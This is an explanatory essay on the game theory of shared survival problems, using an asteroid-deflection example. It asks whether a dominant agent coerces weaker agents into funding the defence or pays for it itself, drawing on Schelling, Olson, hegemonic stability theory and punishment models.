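# Coercive threats in shared survival problems: why a dominant agent may force others to contribute instead of contributing itself

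## A danger shared by one strong agent and several weak ones

In a shared survival problem, several agents all die, or all risk dying, unless enough resources go into stopping a common danger. The agents may be states, soldiers, animals or AI systems. If one of them is strong enough to kill any of the others, it alone can keep its own resources and threaten the others until they contribute to the defence.

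Suppose an asteroid about ten kilometres wide will strike the Earth in eight years. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026), in *Enabling planetary defense*, link an object of that size to the loss of 70 to 75% of life on the planet 66 million years ago. Every government wants the asteroid deflected, and engineers have designed a mission that would do it at a known cost. One state, the strong agent, can pay the full cost. It can also destroy any other state without unacceptable losses to itself, and none of the others, the weak agents, can do the same to it.

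Parts of this case are close to the present. The Aerospace Corporation (2021), an American space research organisation, estimates that a deflection campaign would cost about $1 billion per launch and that nearly 190 countries cannot defend themselves at all. Its *Planetary Defense* says that the United States could decide to launch a mission alone. In 2022 NASA's DART test changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. The test cost $324.5 million in total, according to The Planetary Society's *Cost of the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) mission*. Neither figure is an estimate for a ten-kilometre object. Kendal and colleagues report that most experts see nuclear explosives as the only option available now for anything wider than two kilometres. They also point out that many defensive space technologies have offensive uses, so the state best able to pay for the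 mission may well be the one its neighbours have most reason to fear.

The example of a ten-kilometre asteroid simplifies the problem, because every country wants it stopped and they disagree only about who should pay. Astronomers know of no asteroid a kilometre or more across that is due to hit the Earth in the next century. A smaller one would endanger only the countries along a "risk corridor", so their interests would differ from the rest of the world's from the start.

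States can have that quarrel even when they agree completely on the goal, because the mission works equally well whoever pays for it, and a state can spend whatever it saves on the rocket on something else. In early 2025 astronomers briefly gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and the public saw what Kendal and colleagues call "the activation of a plan to make a plan". Several states had the means to act, but none had a clear mandate. International law does not settle the matter either. Legal experts of the UN-endorsed Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG, 2021) concluded that a state must try to protect its own population as far as its resources allow, but has no duty to help other states in any particular way or to any particular degree. Slides for SMPAG from 2016 list as an open question whether the world needs a treaty on who pays for a deflection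 campaign.

### Public goods and free-riding

Economists call this kind of defence a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the usual definition of a public good as non-rivalrous (one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for anyone else) and non-excludable (nobody can shut others out of it). If Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light. *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009), a Marginal Revolution blog post by a co-author of an economics textbook, explains that the book uses asteroids as its example because deflecting them is a public good for all of humanity and so raises the free-rider problem on a worldwide scale.

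Free-riding means benefiting from protection that others provide without contributing to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, it becomes tempting when what each member receives depends mainly on what the others give, a member would probably lose more than they gain by contributing, and one member's choice has little effect on how much the others contribute. The entry quotes David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, on two neighbours who want to drain a meadow they own in common. They can manage it because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand owners could not, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

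Each of Hume's two neighbours is pivotal: his contribution decides whether the thing happens. A model by Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, makes the idea exact. Each member of a group either makes a fixed contribution or gives nothing, and the good appears only if enough members contribute. In one of their illustrations the group has four members and needs two contributors. The good is worth 1 to each member and a contribution costs 0.2. If the members are states and the good is a deflected asteroid, any one state faces these payoffs:

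| Other states that contribute | Payoff if this state contributes | Payoff if it keeps its resources | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | 0 | Keep |
| One | 0.8 | 0 | Contribute |
| Two or three | 0.8 | 1 | Keep |

The state is pivotal only in the middle row. In the bottom row it survives whether or not it contributes, so contributing would only reduce its payoff by 0.2.

A state seldom knows which row it is in, so it has to rely on probabilities. In this model, contributing pays if the probability of being pivotal is greater than the cost, here 0.2. Suppose each of the other three states contributes independently with probability *p*. The state is pivotal if exactly one of them contributes, which has probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.375, so the state should contribute. At *p* = 0.8 it falls to about 0.1, and the state should keep its money because enough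 of the others will probably contribute without it.

If the danger kills everyone, the two payoffs in the top row should be equal. Nobody can spend savings after the asteroid has landed, so a state that contributed in vain is no worse off than one that contributed nothing. This correction doesn't change either of the two answers just given, because the temptation to free-ride comes from the bottom row, where the world survives and the savings are still worth having.

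A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, such that no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be terrible for everybody. In this game, if no state contributes, no state can save itself by contributing alone, so it is an equilibrium for no state to contribute, even though everyone dies.

Palfrey and Rosenthal, who introduced the model in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, found that there are also better equilibria, in which just the efficient number of members contribute. If there are four states and two contributions are needed, six pairs of states could contribute. Each state contributes in three of these cases and avoids contributing in the other three. Every state prefers any of the six to death, but they can still fight over which it will be.

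### Three kinds of defence

How intense that fight becomes depends on how separate efforts combine to provide protection. Some defences depend on the sum of all efforts. The Richmond Fed's *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) gives the example of greenhouse gas emissions, where each country's cut helps somewhat but is not enough if the others keep polluting. Usually no single agent's contribution decides the outcome. Each agent compares the effort of contributing with the small amount of extra safety it gains from its own contribution, while most of the benefit goes to others.

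Other defences need a fixed total contribution. Anything less is wasted, and anything more adds nothing. The four states in the table need a defence of this kind. Bob and Sally also have to meet a fixed total in another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where they consider buying a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them. If they share the cost, each gains 25. If one buys it alone, the buyer loses 50 and the other gains 100. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by not buying, whatever the other does, so they end up with no station.

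Survival is worth far more than a radio station, and this changes the best choice. If the value to each of them rises from 100 to 1,000 and the cost stays at 150, a lone buyer comes out 850 ahead, while both get nothing if neither buys. Refusing is therefore no longer always the best choice. Bob and Sally would each rather pay for everything than go without, but each would much rather the other paid. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses.

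A defence that one agent can supply alone is a best-shot good, a term the economist Hirshleifer introduced in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) for a good whose level depends on the largest single effort. One successful interception of an asteroid protects everyone, and a second adds nothing. The Richmond Fed article suggests that a best-shot defence may be easier to get, because a wealthy country has the most to lose and can fund it without waiting for anyone, but adds that free-riding could be worse, since everyone can hope that somebody else will act. Hirshleifer's theory predicts worse free-riding, and the results of laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) matched that prediction.

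Hirshleifer contrasted best-shot goods with weakest-link goods, whose level depends on the smallest effort anyone makes. When a community's survival depends on each member doing their duty, every member is pivotal and the temptation to shirk mostly goes away. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. The temptation remains in the asteroid case, because the mission can succeed while most of the world contributes nothing.

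The asteroid case also fits two of these kinds. The mission has a fixed price. For the strong agent the defence is a best-shot good, because it can pay that price alone. The weak agents have to pool their money, and even then they may not have enough. So there are at least two ways to fund the rocket, and the strong agent would clearly prefer that the weak agents pay.

### Threats as conditional plans

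One remedy for free-riding is to punish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Hobbesian solution, after Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people are better off under a ruler with the power to make them keep the peace. Penalties change the bottom row of the table. If the penalty for keeping resources is death, keeping them yields 0 instead of 1, and contributing, at 0.8, becomes the better choice even for a state that is not pivotal. However, finding and punishing free-riders uses up resources that could have gone into the good itself. States also have no ruler of Hobbes's kind. The strong agent has the power to act as one, but it is also one of the agents that might be expected to contribute.

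A coercive threat is a declared intention to harm an agent unless it meets a demand. The target has to believe both that refusing will bring harm and that complying will prevent it. The economist Schelling gives the example "One more step and I shoot" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military strategy. This warning works only if the listener also believes he won't be shot if he stops, because otherwise he has no reason to stop.

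That warning is an example of deterrence, a threat meant to keep someone from acting. Schelling coined the word compellence for a threat meant to make someone act. A side that wants to deter can lay a minefield and wait, and the other side decides whether anything happens. In compellence, the side making the threat has to move first, and the threat has to be more definite. It needs a deadline, or the target can put off complying forever. It also has to specify how much is enough, because "cooperate," unlike "do nothing," is not a clear instruction.

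Ordering a weak state to help pay for the asteroid mission is compellence. The launch date provides a deadline, but the strong agent still has to name a sum and convince the target that payment will end the matter. Schelling says that a promise not to come back and demand "a second mile" is hard to prove in advance, except by a long record of keeping one's word. He adds that compellence often works by applying the punishment until the target gives way, as a blockade does. Destruction cannot be applied until a state pays and then stopped, which is one reason to ask whether a threat of it is credible, that is, whether the target has reason to expect the harm if it refuses.

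There are four main views of what happens next. The first is that the strong agent will coerce the weak ones into paying, because their money would deflect the asteroid as well as its own and using it would cost the strong agent less. The second is that the strong agent will pay for the mission itself, because it has a great deal to lose and cannot be sure that anyone else will pay. The third is that the weak agents will not believe the threat, because killing one of them would destroy a contributor the strong agent needs. The fourth is that the weak agents should refuse to pay even if they believe the threat, because the strong agent gains nothing by threatening an agent that never gives in.

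## Why the strong agent gains by forcing others to pay

On the first view, the strong agent forces the weak ones to contribute because it then has more resources and is just as safe. This view is strongest when the weak agents believe the threat, so we assume for now that they do.

A person can profit from a threat even if carrying it out would cost them money. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions that make extortion possible, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. If Bob believes her, he must choose between losing $1,000 and losing everything. If he pays, Alice gains $1,000 and never spends the $500. According to *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, a companion essay, extortion works well only if the threatener can gain much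 more than it can lose, the target risks much more by refusing than it can save, and the harm falls far more heavily on the target. Alice's threat meets the last condition because pressing the button would cost Bob 20 times as much as it would cost her.

Alice would be in a worse position if Bob had a button too. Suppose Bob's button destroyed $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he was certain to press it if she pressed hers. Carrying out her threat would then cost Alice $2,500 instead of $500. The weak agents in a shared survival problem can't retaliate like this, but unlike Alice and Bob, they and the strong agent face a common danger.

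### The example in numbers

A simple example combines Alice's kind of threat with a defence that requires a fixed amount of resources. Stopping the asteroid takes 100 units. The strong agent has 150 units and values its survival at 1,000. Each of the ten weak agents has 15 units and values its survival at 50. An agent that survives gets the value of its survival plus its unspent units, and an agent that dies gets nothing.

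The strong agent could pay the full 100 and have 50 left, and the weak agents could also cover it with the 150 they hold between them. Without threats, the weak agents have no reason to pay, because each knows the strong agent would rather spend 100 than lose 1,000. They wait, and the strong agent pays. If the strong agent instead threatens to kill any weak agent that doesn't pay 10, and they believe the threat, they raise the whole 100 themselves.

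| Who pays | Strong agent's payoff | Each weak agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent pays 100 | 1,050 | 65 |
| Each weak agent pays 10 | 1,150 | 55 |
| Nobody pays | 0 | 0 |

The threat raises the strong agent's payoff by 100 and lowers the weak agents' combined payoff by 100. The payoffs add up to 1,700 in both of the first two rows, so coercion here only shifts contributions from the strong agent to the weak agents.

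The strong agent's threat to kill a weak agent is more credible than a threat to withhold its own contribution to the rocket. Withholding would mean letting the asteroid hit the strong agent too, and since it has more to lose than anyone, the weak agents can safely ignore that threat. It can destroy one weak agent without stopping the rocket. If a single agent refuses to contribute, the strong agent can add the missing 10 units from its own 150 and still punish the refusal, using whatever resources the punishment requires.

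### When a weak agent pays

How much the strong agent can demand depends on how its target weighs complying against refusing. Let *x* be the contribution demanded and *V* the value of the target's life. Let *p* be the chance that the mission succeeds if the target complies, *p′* the chance that it succeeds if the target refuses, and *q* the chance that the strong agent carries out its threat after a refusal. Assume that the strong agent leaves alone those who comply.

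A weak agent that pays loses *x* and lives if the mission succeeds, so paying is worth *pV* − *x*. One that refuses keeps its money but has two dangers to survive. It lives only if the strong agent spares it, which has probability 1 − *q*, and the mission then succeeds without its help. Refusing is therefore worth (1 − *q*)*p′V*. Paying is at least as good when

*x* ≤ (*p* − (1 − *q*)*p′*)*V*.

The right-hand side is the most that a weak agent will pay, and it is the sum of (*p* − *p′*)*V* and *qp′V*. The first term is what the agent would pay without any threat, because its money makes the mission more likely to succeed. The second is what the threat adds. If the mission would certainly fail without this agent's money, *p′* is zero and the threat adds nothing, since the agent would die anyway if it refused. The threat matters most for a free-rider that expects other people's money to save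 it.

In the example the strong agent can cover a missing 10 units, so one refusal barely changes the odds and *p* equals *p′*. The limit is then simply *qpV*. With *V* = 50 and an even chance that the strong agent carries out its threat, it works out as follows:

| Chance that the mission succeeds | Most a weak agent will pay if *q* = 0.5 | Lowest *q* at which it pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 0.22 |
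| 0.4 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 |

Even a doubtful threat can make a weak agent contribute if the mission will probably succeed. The weak agent will still contribute 10 units when it sees less than a one-in-four chance of punishment. If the mission has only a 20% chance of success, the same agent contributes 10 units only if it is sure that refusing means death. A death threat is weaker when the target expects to die anyway, because the target has less to lose by refusing. A strong agent that wants others to contribute therefore benefits when the mission looks likely to succeed, and has a reason to tell them that it is.

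This result depends on what money is worth to an agent that won't survive. The formula counts the payment as a loss whether or not the agent survives, which makes sense if a state can spend its money on itself in the eight years before impact. If savings were worth something only to survivors, a weak agent would compare the payment with half of everything it stood to lose, and the limit would be 32.5 however likely the mission was to succeed. The strong agent can also threaten those eight years, since a state it destroys today loses them too. If they are worth 10 to a weak agent, an even chance of losing them adds 5 to the limit. At a 20% chance of success, the limit would rise from 5 to 10, just enough for the demand to work. Pessimism about the asteroid therefore weakens the threat but doesn't remove it, as long as the target still has some time left to enjoy.

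The first row of the table also implies that the strong agent could profit from its threat, because the condition does not limit its demand to the cost of the defence. A weak agent would pay up to 22.5 units but has only 15. The strong agent could therefore take all 15 from each of the ten weak agents, spend 100 of the 150 units on the rocket and keep 50.

### A strong agent that cannot pay alone

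Now suppose the strong agent has only 60 units, with everything else unchanged. It can still kill any weak agent, but it can no longer fund the mission alone. Even if it gives everything, the others must contribute the remaining 40 units, and no weak agent has more than 15.

Waiting for the strong agent to contribute is now fatal. As in the game with four states, it is an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, and then everyone dies. Better outcomes are possible without threats. The strong agent could contribute its 60 while four weak agents contribute 10 each, and none of them would then withdraw, because the group would fall short without any one of their contributions. But there are 210 ways to choose the four from the ten weak agents, and every weak agent would rather be one of the six that contribute nothing. Palfrey and Rosenthal's model predicts this conflict over who contributes, though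 the stakes are higher here.

| Who pays | Strong agent's payoff | Weak agents' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Strong agent pays 60, four weak agents pay 10 each | 1,000 | 55 for the four, 65 for the rest |
| Strong agent pays 60, each weak agent pays 4 | 1,000 | 61 |
| Each weak agent pays 10 | 1,060 | 55 |

If the weak agents would otherwise have failed to organise themselves, a threat that makes each of them contribute 10 units raises their payoff from 0 to 55. But if the strong agent contributed its 60 units, the group could survive with only 4 from each weak agent. The other 6 cover the strong agent's share, and a strong agent that believes its threats will work has no selfish reason to demand less.

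The threat is also less certain to work than before, because each weak agent has to guess what the other nine will do. The earlier table showed that at *q* = 0.5, paying 10 makes sense only if the mission has at least a 40% chance of success. A weak agent that expects the others to comply will think success likely enough to pay. One that expects them all to refuse knows that its own 10 and the strong agent's 60 make only 70, too few to succeed, so it may as well keep its money and risk the punishment. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. The strong agent therefore has to convince each target both that the threat might be carried out and that it is working on the others. A public demand to all ten would do this better than ten private ones. Contributing the 60 units first would also help, since four payments would then be enough.

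Governments solve the same problem with taxes. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, an essay on how future societies might fund things that everyone values a little, claims that historically, the method that worked at scale was government forcing individuals to contribute. This gives only limited support to the strong agent, because the essay recommends combining the power to tax with a broad distribution of power, and the weak agents in the example have no say in what they owe.

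### Hegemons that tax

International relations scholars have argued about a similar arrangement for decades. Hegemonic stability theory explains cooperation between states by the leadership of a single dominant state, the hegemon. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) distinguished a benevolent strand, in which the hegemon supplies public goods to everyone, from a coercive strand, in which it makes weaker states contribute. Snidal noted that both strands assume the issues at stake are public goods. Deflecting an asteroid that would kill everyone fits that assumption better than free trade does, since a state can shut others out of its markets.

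The best-known coercive account comes from the political scientist Robert Gilpin. According to *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* (Lanoszka, 2011), Gilpin's hegemon may be able to provide the public goods alone, but it can also extract contributions from weaker states. It becomes something like a government that taxes them and distributes the benefits in its own favour. The strong agent with 150 units closely resembles this hegemon, because it could fund the rocket itself but demands contributions from others instead.

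In a footnote that Lanoszka reports, Snidal raised a difficulty with this account by asking why a hegemon would provide public goods at all. Gilpin's answer seems to be that they make its dominance acceptable to others. But taxes that cost the weaker states more than the goods are worth would defeat that purpose. The motive is much simpler in a shared survival problem. The strong agent wants the asteroid stopped to save its own life, whatever the weak agents think of its leadership.

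Lanoszka also doubts that "coercive" is the right word for Gilpin's hegemon. Democracies and autocracies both tax their people, and states that gain more from a public good than they pay for it have little to complain about. People may even pay willingly once they see that the authorities punish those who don't. The two versions of the example suggest that this objection is partly right. A weak agent that pays 10 ends up with 55, which is far better than dying. But when the strong agent has 150 units, the weak agents would have had the rocket without the threat and ended up with 65, so the threat only makes them poorer. When the strong agent has 60, they might have had no rocket without the threat. Some of them would then gladly pay if they were sure the others would too, and the threat gives them that assurance. Whether the weak agents gain therefore depends on what would have happened without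 the threat, which the two sides have good reason to describe differently.

### A formal model of the hegemon's demands

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes a hegemon that uses trade and finance to demand costly actions from foreign firms and governments that it has no legal authority over. These actions include payments, import restrictions and political concessions. A related paper by the same economists defines power as the ability to get someone to do something they would otherwise not want to do.

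Their hegemon joins threats together. A firm might buy on credit from two suppliers. Without the hegemon, if the firm cheats one supplier, only that supplier stops dealing with it. The hegemon gets both suppliers to cut off any firm that cheats either one. The firm now has more to lose by cheating, so both suppliers can trust it with larger orders and its profits go up. In return, the hegemon can ask for money or a change of policy, as long as the firm does at least as well by accepting the whole package as by rejecting it.

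Clayton and colleagues call that limit a participation constraint. As with the weak agent's compliance condition, the powerful side can raise its demand until the target is indifferent between accepting and refusing. They apply the model to American pressure on European governments and firms to stop using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. They also cite the American demand that European banks stop financing trade between Iran and third countries. The banks' business with the United States was worth more to them than the trade they gave up.

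In the model, the hegemon adds value to the world economy by enforcing agreements that would otherwise fail, but it also destroys value by taking transfers and shifting other countries' choices in its own favour. A planner who cared about everyone would make the same joint threats without the self-serving demands. The strong agent with 60 units can help the group and serve itself, since its threat may save the mission and spare it from contributing its own share. With 150 units, it only takes a transfer.

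Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon extracts no payments from firms at home, because it already counts their profits as its own country's income. Similarly, a strong agent that valued the weak agents' resources as much as its own would gain nothing by making them contribute in its place, since the total is 1,700 whoever contributes. The strong agent therefore gains from coercion only if it values its own resources more than the weak agents', though it need not wish them harm.

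Clayton and colleagues' *Supplement to "A Framework for Geoeconomics"* concludes that blunt threats of the form "do what I say or else" partly defeat themselves when the target expects them to be repeated. Such a threat only makes refusal worse, whereas a joint threat first makes the relationship more valuable to the target, which then has more to lose. A blunt threat works if the strong agent uses it once. But if the target expects the same threat in every later period, staying on good terms with the strong agent is worth less, so the target has less reason to comply today.

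The compliance condition shows that even under a death threat, a weak agent will contribute less now if it expects more demands later. If the mission has a 90% chance of success and *q* is 0.5, a weak agent will contribute up to 22.5. If it expects the strong agent to make two more demands of 10 for later dangers, survival is worth 30 to it instead of 50, and its limit falls to 13.5. If it expects three more, its limit is 9, and it refuses the first demand of 10. The strong agent avoids this problem when there is only one asteroid and the weak agents believe there will be only one demand. The strong agent can therefore collect more on the first demand if it can prove that there won't be what Schelling called "a second mile."

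The supplement also considers two rival hegemons. If both can make exactly the same threats, they undercut each other until neither extracts any payment, and the targets keep the whole benefit. This happens because the hegemons are competing to provide a useful service, enforcing contracts. Two states that could each destroy the weak agents would have no such service to offer. *Factors of extortion scenarios* covers the nearest equivalent, a "threat auction" in which several extortionists compete by making larger and larger threats against the same victim. The essay tentatively concludes that this works badly for the extortionists too, since a victim who cannot satisfy all of them has less reason to give in to any.

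### Punishers who free-ride

The strong agent in the example punishes others for not contributing, while not contributing itself. Some evolutionary biologists think this combination may be quite stable.

Punishment, the usual remedy for free-riding, is itself a public good. The punisher gives up resources and the whole group benefits, so people can free-ride on punishment too. Someone who both contributes and punishes gives up resources twice. Eldakar and Wilson (2008), in *Selfishness as second order altruism*, modelled a "selfish punisher" that punishes other selfish individuals but does not contribute. Its gains from free-riding help offset its losses from punishing. Because selfish punishers hold down the number of other free-riders, selfishness limits itself, and altruists who contribute without punishing can survive alongside them in a stable equilibrium.

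Eldakar and Wilson describe this as a division of labour. In a Binghamton University news article about the research, they explain that altruists in effect compensate the punishers by letting themselves be exploited. The idea came from a study of people in which those most likely to cheat were also the most likely to punish other cheats. In the asteroid example, the compensation is the 100 units the strong agent saves by not buying the rocket. It can spend some of them on watching the weak agents and punishing any that refuse to contribute.

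The model explains how such an arrangement could last, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is desirable. Scientific American's *Why it Pays for Cheaters to Punish Other Cheaters* reports that nothing in the model makes the resulting mix of cheats and cooperators the best one available. In a computer simulation by the same researchers, selfish punishers also became rarer as punishing required less sacrifice, because many others then punished as well. The strong agent keeps its role however little it sacrifices to punish, because punishing still requires too much sacrifice from the weak agents for them to take over.

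That monopoly also spares the strong agent the risk of being punished for not contributing. *On the role of hypocrisy in escaping the tragedy of the commons*, a 2021 paper, again gives contributing and punishing separate costs and lets a player do either, both or neither. Punishers target anyone who fails to contribute, including other punishers, so a hypocrite who punishes without contributing runs some risk of being punished.

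*Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) gives the most direct reply to the case for selfish punishers. It builds on an earlier model, the "corruption game", in which punishers who free-ride are punished less than ordinary free-riders. That model had suggested that some corruption might be good for a society, because corrupt punishers keep everyone else cooperating. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin added a very small reward from cooperators to punishers, such as a little extra social status. This produced a new stable outcome they call righteousness, where nearly everyone both cooperates and punishes, and people are better off than in a corrupt society.

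If the weak agents could bring this about, they would have a good argument against the strong agent's methods. Righteousness can survive some inequality of power, but only if the punishment for a corrupt punisher is greater than what a free-rider gains by not contributing. In the example, the strong agent gains 100 units by not contributing, and the weak agents have no way to punish it. In the model, a population that begins with nearly everyone cooperating and nobody punishing ends up in either general free-riding or corruption. It can move from corruption to righteousness later, but only if punishment becomes harsher and more equal.

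Evolutionary models describe which behaviour spreads over many rounds as successful strategies multiply. A single asteroid threat leaves no time for that, so the models fit better when the same agents face repeated dangers. In that setting, they support the coercive view in one respect, because a punisher that nobody can punish is under no pressure to start contributing.

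## Why the strong agent may pay for the defence itself

On the second view, the strong agent will normally pay for the whole rocket even when it could force the others to contribute, just as it does in the 150-unit example without threats.

### How much each ally contributes

The classic version of this argument is about NATO. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) tried to explain why large members spent a bigger share of their income on defence than small ones, although the European members were nearer the front line. They assumed that each country takes its allies' spending as given and buys more defence until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that country. The allies' defence is like extra income, so the country can spend less on its own forces.

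Suppose that interceptors replace the single rocket. Each costs 5 units and has an independent 50% chance of deflecting the asteroid, and one success is enough. The strong agent still values its survival at 1,000, and for now there is only one weak agent, which values its survival at 50.

| Interceptor | Added chance of survival | Worth to the strong agent | Worth to the weak agent |
|---|---|---|---|
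| First | 50% | 500 | 25 |
| Second | 25% | 250 | 12.5 |
| Third | 12.5% | 125 | 6.25 |
| Fourth | 6.25% | 62.5 | 3.1 |
| Seventh | 0.78% | 7.8 | 0.39 |
| Eighth | 0.39% | 3.9 | 0.2 |

Alone, the strong agent would buy seven interceptors and the weak agent three. When they share a defence, the strong agent still wants only seven in total, so it cuts its own order to four. The weak agent would then save 5 units by dropping one of its three, and lose only 0.39 in safety. It drops all three, and the strong agent replaces them. The only stable outcome is that the strong agent buys seven and the weak agent none. The weak agent gets almost 5% of the benefit without buying any interceptors, and its chance of survival is 99%, compared with 87.5% if it had defended itself alone.

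Olson and Zeckhauser reach the same result with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. They expect a milder imbalance in practice, because the more a country has already given up for defence, the less willing it is to give up more.

The alliance also buys too little. If all ten weak agents join, an eighth interceptor is worth 3.9 to the strong agent and about 2 to the weak agents together. The total of about 5.9 exceeds the interceptor's price of 5, but no single agent values it enough to buy it alone. Olson and Zeckhauser propose sharing the cost of each extra unit in proportion to its benefits, as NATO already did for pipelines and supply depots. The strong agent would pay two-thirds of the eighth interceptor's price, each weak agent would pay one-thirtieth, and all eleven would gain slightly. They think appeals to fairness would achieve less, because small members contribute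 little out of self-interest, not because their morals are worse.

They allow one exception to the uneven sharing. In an all-out war, a country may want defence so badly that it keeps up its own effort however much its allies do, as Britain did between 1941 and 1944 while American strength was growing. An approaching asteroid is also an emergency, but the exception applies only if more money can improve the defence. Once the strong agent has bought a rocket that costs 100 units and is sure to work, another unit from a neighbour makes nobody safer.

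### Privileged groups and benevolent leaders

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it alone. The eleven agents form a privileged group when the strong agent has 150 units, because it would spend 100 to save something worth 1,000. With only 60 units, it wants the rocket just as much but can't buy it, so the prediction that it will pay for everything fails. The ten weak agents wouldn't be privileged on their own either, because none of them would pay 100 to save a life worth 50, even though their lives are worth 500 in total.

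Olson's later encyclopedia entry, *collective action* (2008), described the uneven sharing in such groups as the "exploitation of the great by the small". The small members can do this without any power over the large one, as long as they want the defence less than it does.

The economist Charles Kindleberger applied Olson's reasoning to the world economy. According to Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Kindleberger argued that economic stability is a public good, and that the world will have too little of it unless one dominant state has the interest and the capacity to provide it. The main examples were late nineteenth-century Britain and the mid-twentieth-century United States. A benevolent hegemon of this kind needn't be generous, because it gains from the stability it provides.

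Stone and colleagues consider the wider theory of hegemonic stability "rather thoroughly discredited", and tests of it on international trade have had mixed results. They also describe a more relevant dispute between John Conybeare, who argued that hegemons may have the greatest incentive to exploit weaker nations, and Joanne Gowa, who replied that concern for their long-run reputation could stop them. Concern for reputation could still restrain the strong agent when there is only one asteroid, since it will have to live and trade with the other survivors afterwards, but this is less likely if those survivors will depend on it however it has treated them.

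### When threats are not worth making

Olson and Zeckhauser discuss how the large member might threaten to cut its own spending, to leave a small ally undefended or to drive it out of the alliance. They doubt that the small members would believe any of these threats, for the same reason that the weak agents can ignore a threat to withhold the strong agent's contribution. As Stone and colleagues put it, the United States had no feasible way of threatening to abandon Monaco to the Soviet Union. The theory leaves out threats to attack anyone who doesn't contribute.

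The omission matters for their conclusion that small members usually have the advantage in bargaining. One of their reasons is that even a successful hard bargain would bring the large member only a little extra from a small ally. That is true of a single weak agent, which has just 15 units, but a threat to all ten can bring in the full 100.

Olson did consider force in general. In his encyclopedia entry, he writes that large groups need "selective incentives", rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member has contributed, and that governments began with conquerors who established order because it gave them more to tax. A member of a privileged group could use force as these conquerors did, so the theory needs a reason why it would rather contribute than force others to.

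One reason is that coercion uses up resources. The strong agent ends with 1,050 if it pays for the rocket and 1,150 if its threats work, so threats are worth making only if watching and punishing the weak agents takes less than 100 units. They may also endanger the mission. Weak agents could hide their money, sabotage the launch site or argue until the launch window closes. If the strong agent's own payment would make success certain, it should pay whenever threats would bring a risk of failure above these limits:

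| Value of the strong agent's survival | Limit if coercion uses no resources | Limit if coercion uses 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.6% |

The bottom row shows why an agent with a very large stake may not make threats. Threats can save it at most 100 units, and even a 1% chance of losing 10,000 units is an expected loss of 100, which cancels that saving.

Delay adds to the risk only when time is short. With eight years to go, the strong agent could spend one year making threats and still buy the rocket itself if they failed. If the asteroid were due in ten months, the agent might not have time both to make threats and to build the rocket.

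Unwilling helpers may also do worse work. This matters much more if the strong agent needs engineers than if it needs money, which is worth the same whoever provides it. If forced work achieved 80% as much as willing work, the weak agents would have to supply 125 units instead of 100. If it achieved less than two-thirds as much, all 150 of their units wouldn't be enough, and the strong agent would have to contribute too.

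### Paying people to sign

A voluntary agreement might make threats unnecessary even when the strong agent can't pay for the defence alone. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) starts with a town that must build a six-foot dike before a flood, where any lower dike is useless. Residents may not help because their work would be wasted if too few others joined in, or because they would rather stay at home if enough others did.

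The mayor can deal with these problems one at a time. The table shows what a resident gets under each rule. The numbers are Tabarrok's, except for the payment of 10 in the last row.

| Rule | Sign, others don't | Refuse, others don't | Sign, others do | Refuse, others do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | −100 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people sign | 0 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
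| As above, and signers receive 10 if the plan fails | 10 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

The first rule removes the risk of wasted work, but a resident still does better by staying at home if the others sign. The second makes every resident's signature necessary, so nobody can free-ride. This second rule is an assurance contract, in which pledges bind only if enough people make them. But a resident who expects someone else to refuse has no reason to sign. A town of 25 people has more than 33 million equilibria, and the dike is built in only one of them.

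The payment in the last row turns this into a dominant assurance contract. Signing is now better whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy. If the plan works as intended, everyone signs and the organiser never has to make the payment. Tabarrok compares the payment to a guarantee that depositors will get their money back, which can prevent a bank run and so never has to be paid out. Similarly, the strong agent never has to carry out a successful threat.

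Some experimental evidence supports the idea. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment in which several owners had to agree to sell before a project could go ahead, and those who held out could earn more if it did. By the second half of the sessions, groups with the refund bonus reached the required number of sales nearly twice as often as groups without it. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which bonuses for early contributors also made fundraising more successful. However, in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok suggests that private contracts could pay for ramparts but that fleets and armies may need different institutions.

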